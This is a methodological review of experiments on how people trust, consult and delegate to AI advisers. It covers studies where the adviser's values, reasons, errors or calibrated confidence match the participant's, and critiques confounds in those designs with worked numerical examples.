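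Neither method records the direction of a mismatch. For a participant who picks the cautious option half the time, advisers that pick it 30% and 70% of the time have the same divergence, but people may not see them as equally bad. In the simulated building searches by Bhat and colleagues, trust could become very low when a cautious person had a risk-taking adviser. Reporting whether each adviser was bolder or more cautious than the participant would let readers check whether the direction matters.

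### Did the scores predict trust and delegation?

Cohn and colleagues ran three studies over 12 months. The first tested only whether decision-makers could be told apart. Ten participants, some of them medical professionals, made triage decisions in three scenarios, and experts scored their answers on willingness to deny care, concern for quality of life and concern for the mission. The answers formed clusters, which Cohn and colleagues interpret as distinct styles of judgment. However, ten people are too few to show how common any style is, and clustering methods tend to find groups in most data.

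The participants in the next study were 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. A partner team built some of the synthetic advisers using a language model with instructions and selected cases, and others using a program that retrieves and adapts earlier triage decisions. Participants saw the decisions of anonymous decision-makers and rated how far they trusted each one and whether they would delegate similar decisions to it. They saw no explanations, and nobody told them whether a human or an AI had decided. Withholding the decision-maker's identity kept attitudes to AI out of the ratings, but trust measured this way may differ from trust in a known AI.

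Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute (lives saved or quality of life). Cohn and colleagues blame the profiles, which drew on about 12 test cases per attribute, too few for a detailed curve, and the scenarios, which often left participants unsure how to apply their own strategy. Both explanations are plausible, but the null result is also consistent with alignment making no difference to these participants.

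For the last study, the researchers gave each casualty a standard injury-severity score so that participants could see what was at stake in a choice. They also showed participants the options that the adviser had rejected, and cut each scenario to six test cases. This time, participants were more likely to trust and delegate to decision-makers who matched them on lives saved, but the results for quality of life remained weak or inconsistent. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is impossible to say which one mattered, though the reason cannot be a larger number of answers per scenario, since there were fewer.

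Cohn and colleagues then rescored the same data. Each answer had previously had a fixed score based on expert judgment. The new method, which they call calibration, uses answers from a larger group of people to estimate how likely someone with a given level of an attribute is to make each choice.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why this can help. In the first case, 90% of people who care strongly about lives saved treat the larger group, compared with 60% of people who care little. In the second case, the figures are 70% and 20%. A new participant treats the larger group both times. Someone who cares strongly would do this with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and someone who cares little with a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the answers favour a strong concern by about five to one. Most of that evidence comes from the second case, which separates the two kinds of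 people better, and an expert who gave both answers the same score would have missed this difference.

After the rescoring, alignment predicted both trust and delegation for both attributes. This is encouraging for the method but weaker evidence than a new experiment would provide. Cohn and colleagues developed the rescoring after seeing that quality of life had performed poorly, and they tried it on the same participants. Revising a scoring method after seeing the results gives researchers more chances to find a relationship. A fair test would fix the calibration in advance and apply it to new people, as later work with military medics could do.

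The assumption that attributes are stable over time also needs testing. Cohn and colleagues describe a medic who begins with the patients most likely to survive and moves to the critical ones once enough lives are safe. They see this as one stable value expressed in changing circumstances. That may be right, but almost any change of behaviour could be explained this way afterwards. A researcher could test the claim by predicting beforehand when the medic will switch, or by profiling the same person again months later. Cohn and colleagues leave changes in profiles over time to future research.

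### Measured similarity and perceived similarity

Even an accurate profile may not capture what participants notice about an adviser. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) recruited 89 people through university mailing lists, gave them the Portrait Value Questionnaire and ranked each person's ten values. They assigned each participant five software agents. Agent A promoted the participant's two highest-ranked values, Agent B the next two, and so on down to Agent E, which promoted the two lowest.

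Participants imagined rescuing a hostage from a building. Every agent had found traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, and then gave advice that expressed its two values. An agent that stood for security and self-direction, for example, told the participant to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let the participant choose the equipment. The agents appeared in random order, and after each one the participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

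Participants rated Agents B and C as more similar to themselves than Agent A, although the design intended A to be the most similar and E the least. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore analysed perceived similarity instead of the five assigned levels. Perceived similarity correlated with trust at 0.46 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. Its correlation with willingness to rely on the agent, which is closer to trust as defined here, was lower, at 0.37. More than 72% of participants chose to take along the agent they had rated highest for similarity and trust.

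Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as a positive effect of similar values on trust, but the evidence does not establish the direction of causation. The experiment varied how similar each agent's values were meant to be to the participant's, but participants did not perceive the similarity as intended. The remaining relationship is between ratings of similarity and trust that the same person gave the same agent, one straight after the other. People who liked an agent's advice for any reason, such as its balance, may have rated it higher on both.

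The failed manipulation is perhaps more useful to other researchers than the correlation. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the situation changed which values mattered. Among participants who found Agent B more similar to themselves than Agent A, A often promoted self-direction or universalism, while B often promoted security or stimulation, values more relevant to a hostage rescue. The questionnaire measured what people value in general. Researchers could instead ask participants which values matter in the scenario, or use test cases set in it.

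They also suspect that some participants read different values into the advice than the ones intended. Three researchers needed three rounds of revision to agree on each text, but a participant saw it only once. The security and self-direction text could easily seem inconsistent, since participants are told to obey protocol and then left to decide for themselves. A short pilot in which other people guess the values behind each text would reveal such problems before the main experiment.

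The ranking may have made the problem worse by exaggerating small differences. In an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, three values have the same questionnaire score. The participant has to break the tie, and two of the values then go to Agent B and one to Agent C. The two agents count as different levels of similarity, although those values scored the same.

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, studied decisions instead of ratings. They randomly assigned online workers to decide kidney allocation dilemmas without AI recommendations, with recommendations from an AI whose values were similar to theirs, or with recommendations from a dissimilar AI. The dissimilar AI influenced decisions more overall, but when people disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to change their decision if its values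 were similar to theirs.

These findings are compatible because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose that in 100 decisions, a similar AI disagrees with the person 20 times and changes their mind in 40% of those cases, or eight times. A dissimilar AI that disagrees 60 times and changes their mind in 25% of those cases does so 15 times. An experimenter who counted only the total number of changes would conclude that people rely more on an AI that does not share their values.

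The higher rate for the similar AI may have a simpler cause than shared values. An adviser with the participant's own priorities will mostly disagree about close calls, where people change their minds easily whoever is advising them. A dissimilar adviser will also disagree about cases the participant is sure about. A researcher could separate these explanations by recording how confident people are before they see the advice and comparing the advisers on equally close cases.

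Narayanan and colleagues found that the effect came from the values the AI displayed through its recommendations, not from people perceiving the AI as similar. In the hostage experiment, perceived similarity tracked trust, but measured similarity did not produce the expected ratings. The outcomes differ, since a person can be swayed by an adviser without being able to say that it resembles them. The hostage agents also expressed their values in words, and participants had to judge those values right after reading them. An experiment that measures both kinds of similarity should probably ask about perceived similarity last, because the question may prompt people to look for shared values they would otherwise have missed.

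## Separating agreement on the decision from agreement on the reasons

An adviser that shares a participant's priorities will usually make the same decisions, so people who prefer it may value its reasoning, or they may just like to hear that they are right.

An AI's agreement can reassure people even when it gives no reasons. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which people gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then could change their answer. When the suggestion matched their first answer, they almost never changed it and tended to become more confident in it. This reassurance may lead people to think better of the adviser, regardless of how it produced the suggestion.

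This is a particular problem for experiments that show participants only decisions. In the triage studies by Cohn and colleagues, participants saw each decision-maker's choices but no explanation, so those who trusted a decision-maker with similar attributes may simply have liked its choice of patients.

Some invented ratings out of 10 show how misleading the result can be:

| | Adviser gives the participant's reasons | Adviser gives other reasons |
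|---|---|---|
| **Recommends the participant's option** | 8 | 7 |
| **Recommends the other option** | 5 | 4 |

An experiment with one matching and one mismatched adviser would usually produce only the scores of 8 and 4. The researcher might attribute the four-point gap to shared reasoning, although three of those points come from agreement on the decision.

### Crossing two decisions with two justifications

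In a crossed design, the researcher takes one case with two options and writes four replies, pairing each option with each of two justifications. Comparing replies that recommend the same option isolates the effect of the reasons, and comparing replies that share a justification isolates the effect of the decision. The researcher can also test whether the effect of one kind of agreement depends on the other. For instance, shared reasons might matter only when the adviser disagrees about the decision, because people may not look closely at an argument for something they already want to do.

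The crossed replies are hard to write if the adviser follows a strict rule. An adviser that gives kidneys to whoever will gain the most years of life cannot recommend the patient who will gain fewer. It could share the participant's priority and still pick the other patient if it estimated the gains differently, but participants might reject it because they doubted its medical estimates. Crossed replies are easier to write for broad values such as care or fairness, since people can argue for most decisions in the name of care. But a participant who cares about friends may not recognise an argument from care for letting a friend down as their own reason.

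Park and colleagues used broad values from Schwartz's list. They started with 200 everyday dilemmas from MoReBench, which includes expert notes on what good reasoning about each case should consider. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, independently matched the two sides of each dilemma to values on the list. The researchers kept the 18 dilemmas for which both models named the same pair of opposed values, such as care for friends and personal success, rated the fit as high, and judged that an ordinary adult could face the situation and that reasonable people could disagree about it.

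GPT-5.5 then retold each dilemma in the first person and wrote the four replies, each 35 to 50 words long. Another model, which did not know the intended answers, tried to identify the option and the value in every reply, and 12 dilemmas passed this check. Human annotators checked 11 of these, and the researchers chose eight. The annotators identified the recommended option in 98% of replies. They recognised the intended value in 92% of replies that argued for the option that value naturally favours, and in 88% of replies that argued for the opposite option.

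In one of the eight dilemmas, the narrator's best friend, Maya, has spent months planning her 30th birthday party and is anxious about it. The narrator is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday, and asks whether to go to the party or stay home and prepare. In condensed form, the replies were:

| | Reasons from benevolence | Reasons from achievement |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to the party** | Maya has told you how vulnerable she feels, and close friends turn up when it matters. | Honouring a hard commitment under pressure builds your reputation as disciplined and reliable. |
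| **Stay home and prepare** | Care has to be sustainable, so protect the friendship and see her when you can be fully present. | Monday will test your competence, and rest and focus now will protect your standing at work. |

The 121 participants, recruited online, first completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Someone who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement then saw replies from three advisers. The fully aligned adviser recommended the party out of care for Maya. The decision-aligned adviser also recommended the party, but for the sake of the participant's reputation. The reason-aligned adviser recommended staying home, out of care for Maya.

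For someone who scored higher on achievement, the same texts represented different kinds of alignment. The fully aligned adviser told this person to stay home and do well on Monday, and the reason-aligned adviser told them to go to the party because it would build their reputation. Each adviser kept the same kind of alignment through all eight dilemmas. After reading the three replies side by side, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

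### What participants chose

Participants chose the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned adviser 31% and the decision-aligned adviser 29%. The reason-aligned adviser led the fully aligned adviser by 8.3 percentage points (p = .006) and the decision-aligned adviser by 10.1 (p = .002), and both leads are unlikely to be due to chance.

Park and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice partly to hear an alternative, and are more open to one that appeals to their own values. On this account, the reason-aligned adviser would be a kind of devil's advocate who argues from the participant's own principles. If so, users would not want an adviser built to agree with them. The researchers add that they recorded only which adviser people selected, so they cannot tell whether anyone wanted another view or reconsidered a decision.

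The two comparisons that change one thing at a time provide less support for the importance of shared reasons than the 40% figure does. The fully aligned and decision-aligned advisers recommended the same option for different reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The fully aligned adviser was ahead by 1.9 points (p = .54, 95% CI −3.7 to 7.2). The fully aligned and reason-aligned advisers appealed to the same value but recommended different options, and participants preferred the reason-aligned adviser, whose recommendation went against their measured values. On this evidence, recommending a different option made an adviser more attractive, while shared reasons had no detectable effect on their own.

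No participant saw an adviser that was misaligned on both the decision and the reasons. In the Maya dilemma, a participant who put benevolence first never saw the plain argument that Monday's presentation matters more. If that reply had been as popular as the caring argument for staying home, the reason-aligned adviser's success would not have been due to its reasons. Park and colleagues could have tested this by showing participants the fourth reply, which they had already written and checked for every dilemma.

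The data do rule out one simple explanation, novelty. The argument that caring for Maya means missing her party is less predictable than the usual one, and participants may have found it more interesting. But the decision-aligned adviser also made unexpected arguments, and it was no more popular than the fully aligned one.

### Were participants choosing agreement after all?

Park and colleagues derived the "aligned" decision from questionnaire scores and do not report asking participants what they would do. Someone who values benevolence above achievement might still stay home before the presentation because they know what burnout is like. For this person, the reason-aligned adviser is the one that agrees with both their decision and their reasons.

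Agreement on the decision alone could explain the whole result. Suppose participants ignore the reasons and pick any adviser that agrees with their decision. In 60% of cases, they choose the option their values favour. Two advisers agree with them and they pick one at random, so each of these advisers gets 30% of all choices. In the remaining 40% of cases, they choose the other option. Only the reason-aligned adviser agrees with them, so it gets all of those choices.

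| | Fully aligned | Decision-aligned | Reason-aligned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed by Park and colleagues | 31% | 29% | 40% | not shown |
| Choosing only by agreement, three advisers | 30% | 30% | 40% | not shown |
| Choosing only by agreement, four advisers | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

People who always chose agreement would therefore produce almost exactly the pattern that looks like a preference for disagreement. The reason-aligned adviser would be chosen most often because no other adviser recommended its option, as a candidate can win when two similar opponents split the vote.

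The 60% is an assumption chosen because it fits, so the match does not prove that participants behaved this way. The assumption is plausible, though, because annotators found it hard to tell apart the reasons in replies that recommended the same option. On a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons), their average rating was 3.02, and only 24% of ratings were 4 or 5. Participants who could barely distinguish two advisers would have split their choices between them.

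The other finding comes from participants' written explanations of which adviser they preferred overall. The most common theme, in 31 of the 95 explanations analysed, was that the adviser matched the participant's own thinking, values or choices. Of those 31 people, nine had chosen the fully aligned adviser, 12 the decision-aligned one and 10 the reason-aligned one. Participants often said they wanted an adviser that agreed with them, but the questionnaire did not predict which one they would see that way. Mehrotra and colleagues also found, in their hostage experiment, that the agents with the best-matched values were not the ones participants felt were most similar to them.

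The last row of the table suggests a test. If people choose only by agreement, adding the fourth adviser should cut the reason-aligned adviser's share roughly in half. If they want an alternative argued from their own values, the reason-aligned adviser should keep most of its lead over the newcomer. Researchers could also ask participants what they would do before showing them any replies, then score agreement against that answer. Answering first might make people defend their choice, so researchers should probably ask only half of them beforehand. The annotators have already said what they would do in each dilemma and completed the questionnaire, so their answers could show whether people depart from their measured values as often as 40% of the time.

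The results may also show only that people enjoy a respectable argument for the tempting option, which would be a narrower finding than a preference for alternatives. Most participants (88%) gave more weight to the welfare of others than to their own success and status, so in the four dilemmas about that conflict, the reason-aligned adviser usually gave them an unselfish reason to do what benefited them. In one dilemma, about a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics, it told most people to take the job because they could press for better conduct from the inside.

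The preference for the reason-aligned adviser was stronger in these four dilemmas than in the four that set independence against conformity or security. Park and colleagues accept that the preference may depend on the particular values and recommendations people saw. They also deliberately chose dilemmas with sharply opposed values, which are not typical of everyday life. GPT-5.5 classified only 57 of the original 200 dilemmas as setting such values against each other. More often, the conflict was between neighbouring values, such as caring for one person and keeping a family stable.

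### New tasks and the option to refuse

After the dilemmas, participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what any adviser would say. For six tasks, which included apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and screening job candidates, they chose one adviser to consult and one to act for them. For five messages from friends who needed advice, they chose between writing the reply themselves and editing an adviser's draft. This time they could refuse all three advisers. The shares for each adviser below exclude refusals.

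| | Fully aligned | Decision-aligned | Reason-aligned | Refused all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask, after reading the replies | 31% | 29% | 40% | not offered |
| Consult on a personal matter | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Consult on a decision affecting others | 34% | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| Draft a message | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Act in a personal matter | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Act in a decision affecting others | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

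In the new tasks, the reason-aligned adviser lost its lead, and no adviser was reliably ahead of the others. Compared with the first part of the study, preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the reason-aligned adviser towards the fully aligned one (p = .001). Park and colleagues think people may welcome a contrary view when they keep the final say, but pay more attention to the likely decision when an adviser will decide for them. They also warn against attributing the whole change to the advisers' greater autonomy, because the tasks were different and participants could no longer see the replies.

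The figures for the separate roles fit the autonomy explanation poorly. If people wanted agreement more as they gave up control, the fully aligned adviser should have had its largest lead when advisers acted for them. Its lead over the reason-aligned adviser was 6.7 points for consulting, 8.9 for drafting and only 1.6 for acting, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The figures for acting exclude the 28 of 121 participants who never let any adviser act.

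Hiding the replies may be enough to explain the change. A participant who picks whichever adviser agrees with them about Maya's party cannot do the same for an apology when no adviser has recommended anything yet. They have to rely on a general impression of three advisers, two of which sounded much alike, so one would expect a roughly even split. Participants could open a recap of each adviser's earlier decisions, but those concerned different problems.

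The refusals are better evidence about autonomy. Overall, participants refused every adviser in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about acting. The 26-point difference between consulting and acting is the most reliable comparison because the same people answered both questions about the same six tasks. However, both questions about each task appeared on one screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently. Drafting's position between the two is harder to interpret because it involved different situations. Every task was also hypothetical, so nobody saved effort by delegating or faced the consequences of a bad apology.

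In an exploratory analysis, people with stronger value priorities refused to use the advisers more often. The researchers divided participants into thirds by the gap between their scores for the competing values. Those with the smallest gaps refused to let any adviser draft a message in 16% of cases, compared with 41% for those with the largest gaps. They refused to consult any adviser in 5% and 17% of cases, respectively. The questionnaire indicates most clearly which option suits people with large gaps, so their advisers were probably the best matched, yet these people were the least willing to use them. They may have strong views about what to say to a friend, or they may have noticed that every adviser produced short, one-sided arguments. As Park and colleagues point out, participants could not question the advisers, explain their own values or see how an adviser adapted over time.

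### Agreement and explanations in simulated triage

The triage experiment by Smith and colleagues examined agreement and explanations together, but it did not cross decisions with reasons. Each of the 263 civilians first chose whom to treat in a short scenario. They then saw what a synthetic decision-maker chose in a similar scenario and rated how much they trusted the decision-maker. There were four pairs of scenarios, each with similar patients. In one pair, for example, both scenarios included a child who would have a better quality of life after treatment, but the child's gender and injury differed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see an explanation of the decision-maker's choice, to have one available behind a button or to have none.

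Smith and colleagues randomised the explanations but did not assign agreement directly. They appear to have fixed the decision-maker's choices in advance, with half of the participants first seeing it choose one option and half the other. Agreement therefore depended partly on what the participant had chosen. They do not make clear whether each participant eventually saw both choices.

Even if the decision-maker's choices were evenly balanced, this method could produce a false effect of agreement on trust when one option is more popular. Suppose 80 of 100 participants would treat the child, and the decision-maker treats the child for half of them. Everyone gives it a trust rating of 4 if it treats the child and 3 if it does not, whether or not they agree with it. Of the 50 people who agree with the decision-maker, 40 have seen it treat the child, compared with 10 of the 50 who disagree. The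 average rating is therefore 3.8 among those who agree and 3.2 among those who disagree. Comparing people who saw the same choice would remove the false effect, but the reported analysis does not include which option the decision-maker chose.

With that caution, agreement was associated with more trust. It multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.87 (p = .02), so if half the ratings were above some point on the scale without agreement, about 65% would be above it with agreement. Leaving out the explanation multiplied the odds by 0.64, which would lower the share from half to about 39%, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

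Both figures use the group with the explanation behind a button as the comparison. The 1.87 is the effect of agreement in that group. Multiplying it by the estimated adjustments for the other two groups gives about 2.0 when the explanation was displayed and 2.6 when there was none. Neither adjustment was significant (p = .89 and p = .36), so agreement may have mattered equally in all three groups.

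Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when participants already agreed with the AI. Their estimates show a slightly larger effect among participants who disagreed. Compared with having an explanation behind a button, having none multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among participants who disagreed and by about 0.90 among those who agreed. However, these estimates are too uncertain to support either pattern.

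The link between agreement and trust was also weak. The correlation was 0.15 among the 218 participants from Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 from Amazon's online labour market, so agreement accounted for about 2% and 5% of the variation in trust. Even some of this link may come from the survey, which included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's. People are more likely to agree with such a statement after seeing someone make the same choice as they did, whether or not they would trust that person with the next patient.

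The experiment cannot show whether shared reasons would add to trust, because the researchers did not match the explanations to participants' own reasons. Participants who were given no explanation could also supply their own. Someone who treated the child because of the years it had left to live might assume that a decision-maker who did the same had the same reason. A crossed version would first ask participants why they made their choice. It could then show the decision-maker treating either the child or the other casualty, and explain either choice by the years that casualty had left or by the fact that they could be treated fastest.

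## Holding accuracy constant when there is a right answer

A prediction about whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years turns out to be right or wrong, whereas reasonable people can disagree about who should get a kidney. When there is a right answer, an adviser that reasons like the participant tends to make the same mistakes. Researchers therefore have to set how often the adviser is wrong separately from how often it is wrong about the same cases as the participant.

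### Accuracy and the overlap of errors

If a participant gets 70% of yes/no questions right, an adviser gets 80% right, and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question must match, so the participant and adviser agree on 62% of questions. At least one of them is right on 94%.

If the adviser is still right 80% of the time but errs only on questions that the participant also gets wrong, they agree on 90% of questions, but at least one of them is right on only 80%. The table also shows the opposite extreme, in which the adviser errs only where the participant is right.

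| Where the adviser errs | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the participant errs | 70% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Independently of the participant | 56% | 6% | 62% | 94% |
| Only where the participant is right | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The last column gives the score of a participant who takes all the good advice and rejects all the bad. A participant who did the reverse would get the score in the "both right" column. The adviser with shared errors can therefore move a participant's score only between 70% and 80%, while the one with independent errors could raise it to 94% or lower it to 56%. Each extra percentage point of shared error raises agreement by two points and lowers the best possible score by one. Ranking these advisers by agreement would therefore put them in the reverse order of how much they could help.

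The adviser's accuracy needs its own setting because changing it also changes how often the adviser agrees with the participant. Raising the accuracy of the adviser with independent errors from 80% to 90% would raise its agreement with this participant from 62% to 66%. An adviser that copied the participant perfectly would agree on every question but be right on only 70%. If participants preferred an 80% accurate adviser to this copy, they might dislike advice that resembles their own thinking, or they might have noticed that the copy was wrong more often.

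Participants can notice this only if they learn the right answers. Without feedback, a participant who was sure of all their own answers would conclude that the adviser with shared errors was 90% accurate and the one with independent errors was 62% accurate, although both are right 80% of the time.

### An invented task with preset errors

The simplest way to control an adviser's errors is to invent the task as well as the adviser. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended a label for each object, either defective or not defective. Accepting the recommendation earned workers 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that always produced the right label but paid nothing.

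The researchers generated the right labels at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects. Workers could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles. With Marvin right 80% of the time, a worker who accepted all his answers would win $3.20 and lose $3.20 over 100 objects. Any earnings above zero therefore reflect how well the worker has learned Marvin's errors.

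With 25 workers in each condition, teams earned more when the errors followed one simple rule, such as red squares, than when they covered both red squares and small circles. Workers did worst when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. Even late in the game, only about half of them chose the better action. Bansal and colleagues conclude that teams can perform differently with equally accurate AIs. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably also removed some who had tried and failed to learn the pattern of errors.

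*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, used the same game to study updates to the AI. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors, and the teams did better. For example, Marvin might go from getting all blue squares wrong to getting only small blue squares wrong. For another group, Marvin started making errors on objects it had previously got right, and those teams did worse than they would have with the less accurate version.

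The payments explain how this can happen. At 80% accuracy, a worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails accepts 80 recommendations out of 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose Marvin improves to 85%, but all 15 remaining errors fall on objects the worker has learned to trust. A worker who keeps the same habits now earns $2.60 from 65 correct acceptances and loses $2.40 on 15 wrong ones. An unannounced update to a commercial chatbot could disrupt an experiment in the same way, even if it improved the chatbot.

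Bansal and colleagues say they would ideally have run such studies in real workplaces, but there they would have had less control over the AI's performance and might have ended up measuring differences in the experts' experience. Their game avoids both problems, but it cannot test the effect of shared mistakes, because the workers have no opinions about the objects and the button is never wrong.

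### Errors that most people would make

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, used tasks on which people make mistakes. Participants judged whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. The researchers first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases from one of these tasks without help, to find out which cases were hard.

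They then built the advisers by starting with the right answers and changing some of them. Human-like advisers were wrong on the cases that people most often got wrong, anti-human-like advisers on the cases that people most often got right, and a third type on cases picked at random. Each type came in two versions. One was as accurate as a majority vote of the people in the first study (60% for reoffending, 64% for dating and 76% for age). The other was right 84% of the time on every task. Across the three tasks, this made 18 advisers.

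In the main experiment, each of 596 participants worked with one adviser. They answered a case, saw the advice and answered again. For the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right, so they could form an impression of the adviser. For the other 25, they got no feedback, but gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

Participants thought the human-like advisers were about 6 percentage points more accurate than the anti-human-like ones, although the two were equally accurate. They also rated them as more useful and more predictable, by 0.4 and 0.6 points on a five-point scale. The effect on their answers depends on what one counts:

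| | Human-like adviser | Anti-human-like adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser disagreed with the first answer | 26% of cases | 57% of cases |
| Participant then switched to the adviser's answer | 43% of disagreements | 26% of disagreements |
| Switches as a share of all cases | 11% | 15% |

People were more willing to follow a human-like adviser when it disagreed with them, but it disagreed less often and so changed fewer answers. Narayanan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared AIs that shared people's values about kidney allocation with AIs that did not.

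As with the kidney AIs, people may have deferred to the similar adviser more often because they were less sure of the answers that differed from its own. At the lower accuracy level, a human-like adviser effectively gave the majority's answer to every case, so anyone who disagreed with it had given a minority answer and may have been guessing.

Similarity did not help people tell good advice from bad. According to the paper's regression estimates, participants who disagreed with a human-like adviser switched 47% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. With an anti-human-like adviser, they switched 36% of the time when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. This difference was larger with the anti-human-like adviser, probably because it made its mistakes on easy cases.

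In an exploratory analysis, participants' accuracy rose slightly more with the anti-human-like advisers (p < .05). But participants with these advisers fell further short of the accuracy they could have reached by always picking the right answer when either they or the adviser had it. They were thus less willing to take advice, even though their advisers had more to offer.

"Human-like" here means like the average person in the first study. To build an adviser that resembles an individual, a researcher would need a record of that person's mistakes. The researcher would also have to choose whether to control how many errors the adviser shares with that person. This experiment did not face that choice because its advisers had no reasoning style apart from their errors. Suppose a researcher gives two advisers different styles and picks 20 cases on which the participant is wrong six times and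 each adviser is wrong four times, including two cases that the participant also gets wrong. Both advisers then agree with the participant on 14 cases, so a difference in trust can't come from accuracy or agreement. This design shows whether people like the style itself, but it removes the extra errors that a like-minded adviser would normally share with the participant. To find out whether people would be better off with an adviser that thinks as they do, a researcher has to keep the errors which that way of thinking produces.

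### When the AI's confidence and the user's do not fit together

Many advisers also state how confident they are. Researchers usually want this figure to be calibrated, which means that of the patients an AI gives a 60% chance of having a disease, 60% have it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that even a perfectly calibrated figure can prevent a rational user from making the best decisions if it does not fit with the user's own confidence.

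In an invented example, a doctor either doubts or suspects that a patient has a disease, and an AI puts the chance at 40% or 60%. The four combinations are equally common, and the table gives the share of patients in each combination who have the disease.

| | Doctor doubts it | Doctor suspects it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI says 40%** | 10% | 70% |
| **AI says 60%** | 80% | 40% |

The AI is calibrated, because its 40% prediction matches the average of 10% and 70%, and its 60% prediction matches the average of 80% and 40%. The doctor's suspicions are also informative, since 55% of the patients they suspect have the disease, compared with 45% of the others. Yet the disease is less likely when both the AI and the doctor lean towards it than when only one does. This could happen if both mistake the same harmless shadow on a scan for a sign of the disease.

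The best policy is to diagnose the disease in the 70% and 80% groups only, which is right for 75% of patients. But a doctor following it who suspects the disease would diagnose it when the AI says 40% and not when the AI says 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never changes a yes to a no because their own confidence or the AI's has risen, with everything else the same. Under this assumption, the best a doctor can do is diagnose everyone outside the 10% group, which is right for 70% of patients.

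The AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the user's if the outcome never becomes less likely when one or both are more confident and neither is less. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

error = largest value of P(yes | a, h) − P(yes | a′, h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here a and a′ are the AI's confidence levels, h and h′ are the human's, and P(yes) is the true chance of the outcome. In the example, the largest drop is from 80% to 40%, so the error is 0.40. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that without violations, a rational user can always reach the best decisions, and that the possible loss grows with the size of the violations. This kind of alignment does not require the human and the AI to share values or reasons.

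They also show how to achieve this by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, a method called multicalibration. In the example, the AI would give a figure of 10%, 70%, 80% or 40% depending on the group, and the doctor could follow it. The drawback is that the AI needs the user's confidence level before it gives its own estimate.

To check the theory, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans about the period of a painting, sarcasm in online comments, the city in a photograph and people's incomes. People with AI help did better than the AI alone only on the city task, where the alignment was closest. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers called for an experiment that varied alignment within one task.

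### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ran that experiment two years later, in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people online. Of these, 401 played the main game in four groups of about 100, and the other 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI.

In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's estimate and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess added 12 pence to their bonus, and each wrong one took 12 pence away.

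Three of the groups had the same calibrated AI. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. One group saw a fair sample, which gave an alignment error of 0.06. Another saw a sample skewed away from the AI's estimate, which gave an error of 0.10. The least aligned group saw a sample skewed towards and beyond the AI's estimate, which gave an error of 0.20.

Pushing people towards the AI's estimate makes alignment worse. Suppose the AI's estimate is 62% and the pile contains either 45 or 35 red cards. With the skew used for the least aligned group, participants would see about 9 reds among their 21 cards if the pile had 45, and about 17 if it had 35. For the same AI estimate, they would then be more confident of red when red is less likely.

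The fourth group saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers recalibrated the AI's estimates to suit participants' confidence. This reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12.

The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the more common colour in the pile, which is always the better bet. Among participants whose first guess was wrong, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with the right colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. The recalibrated AI raised the rate of right final guesses by about 2 percentage points whether the first guess was right or wrong, but the evidence was strong only for participants whose first guess was right.

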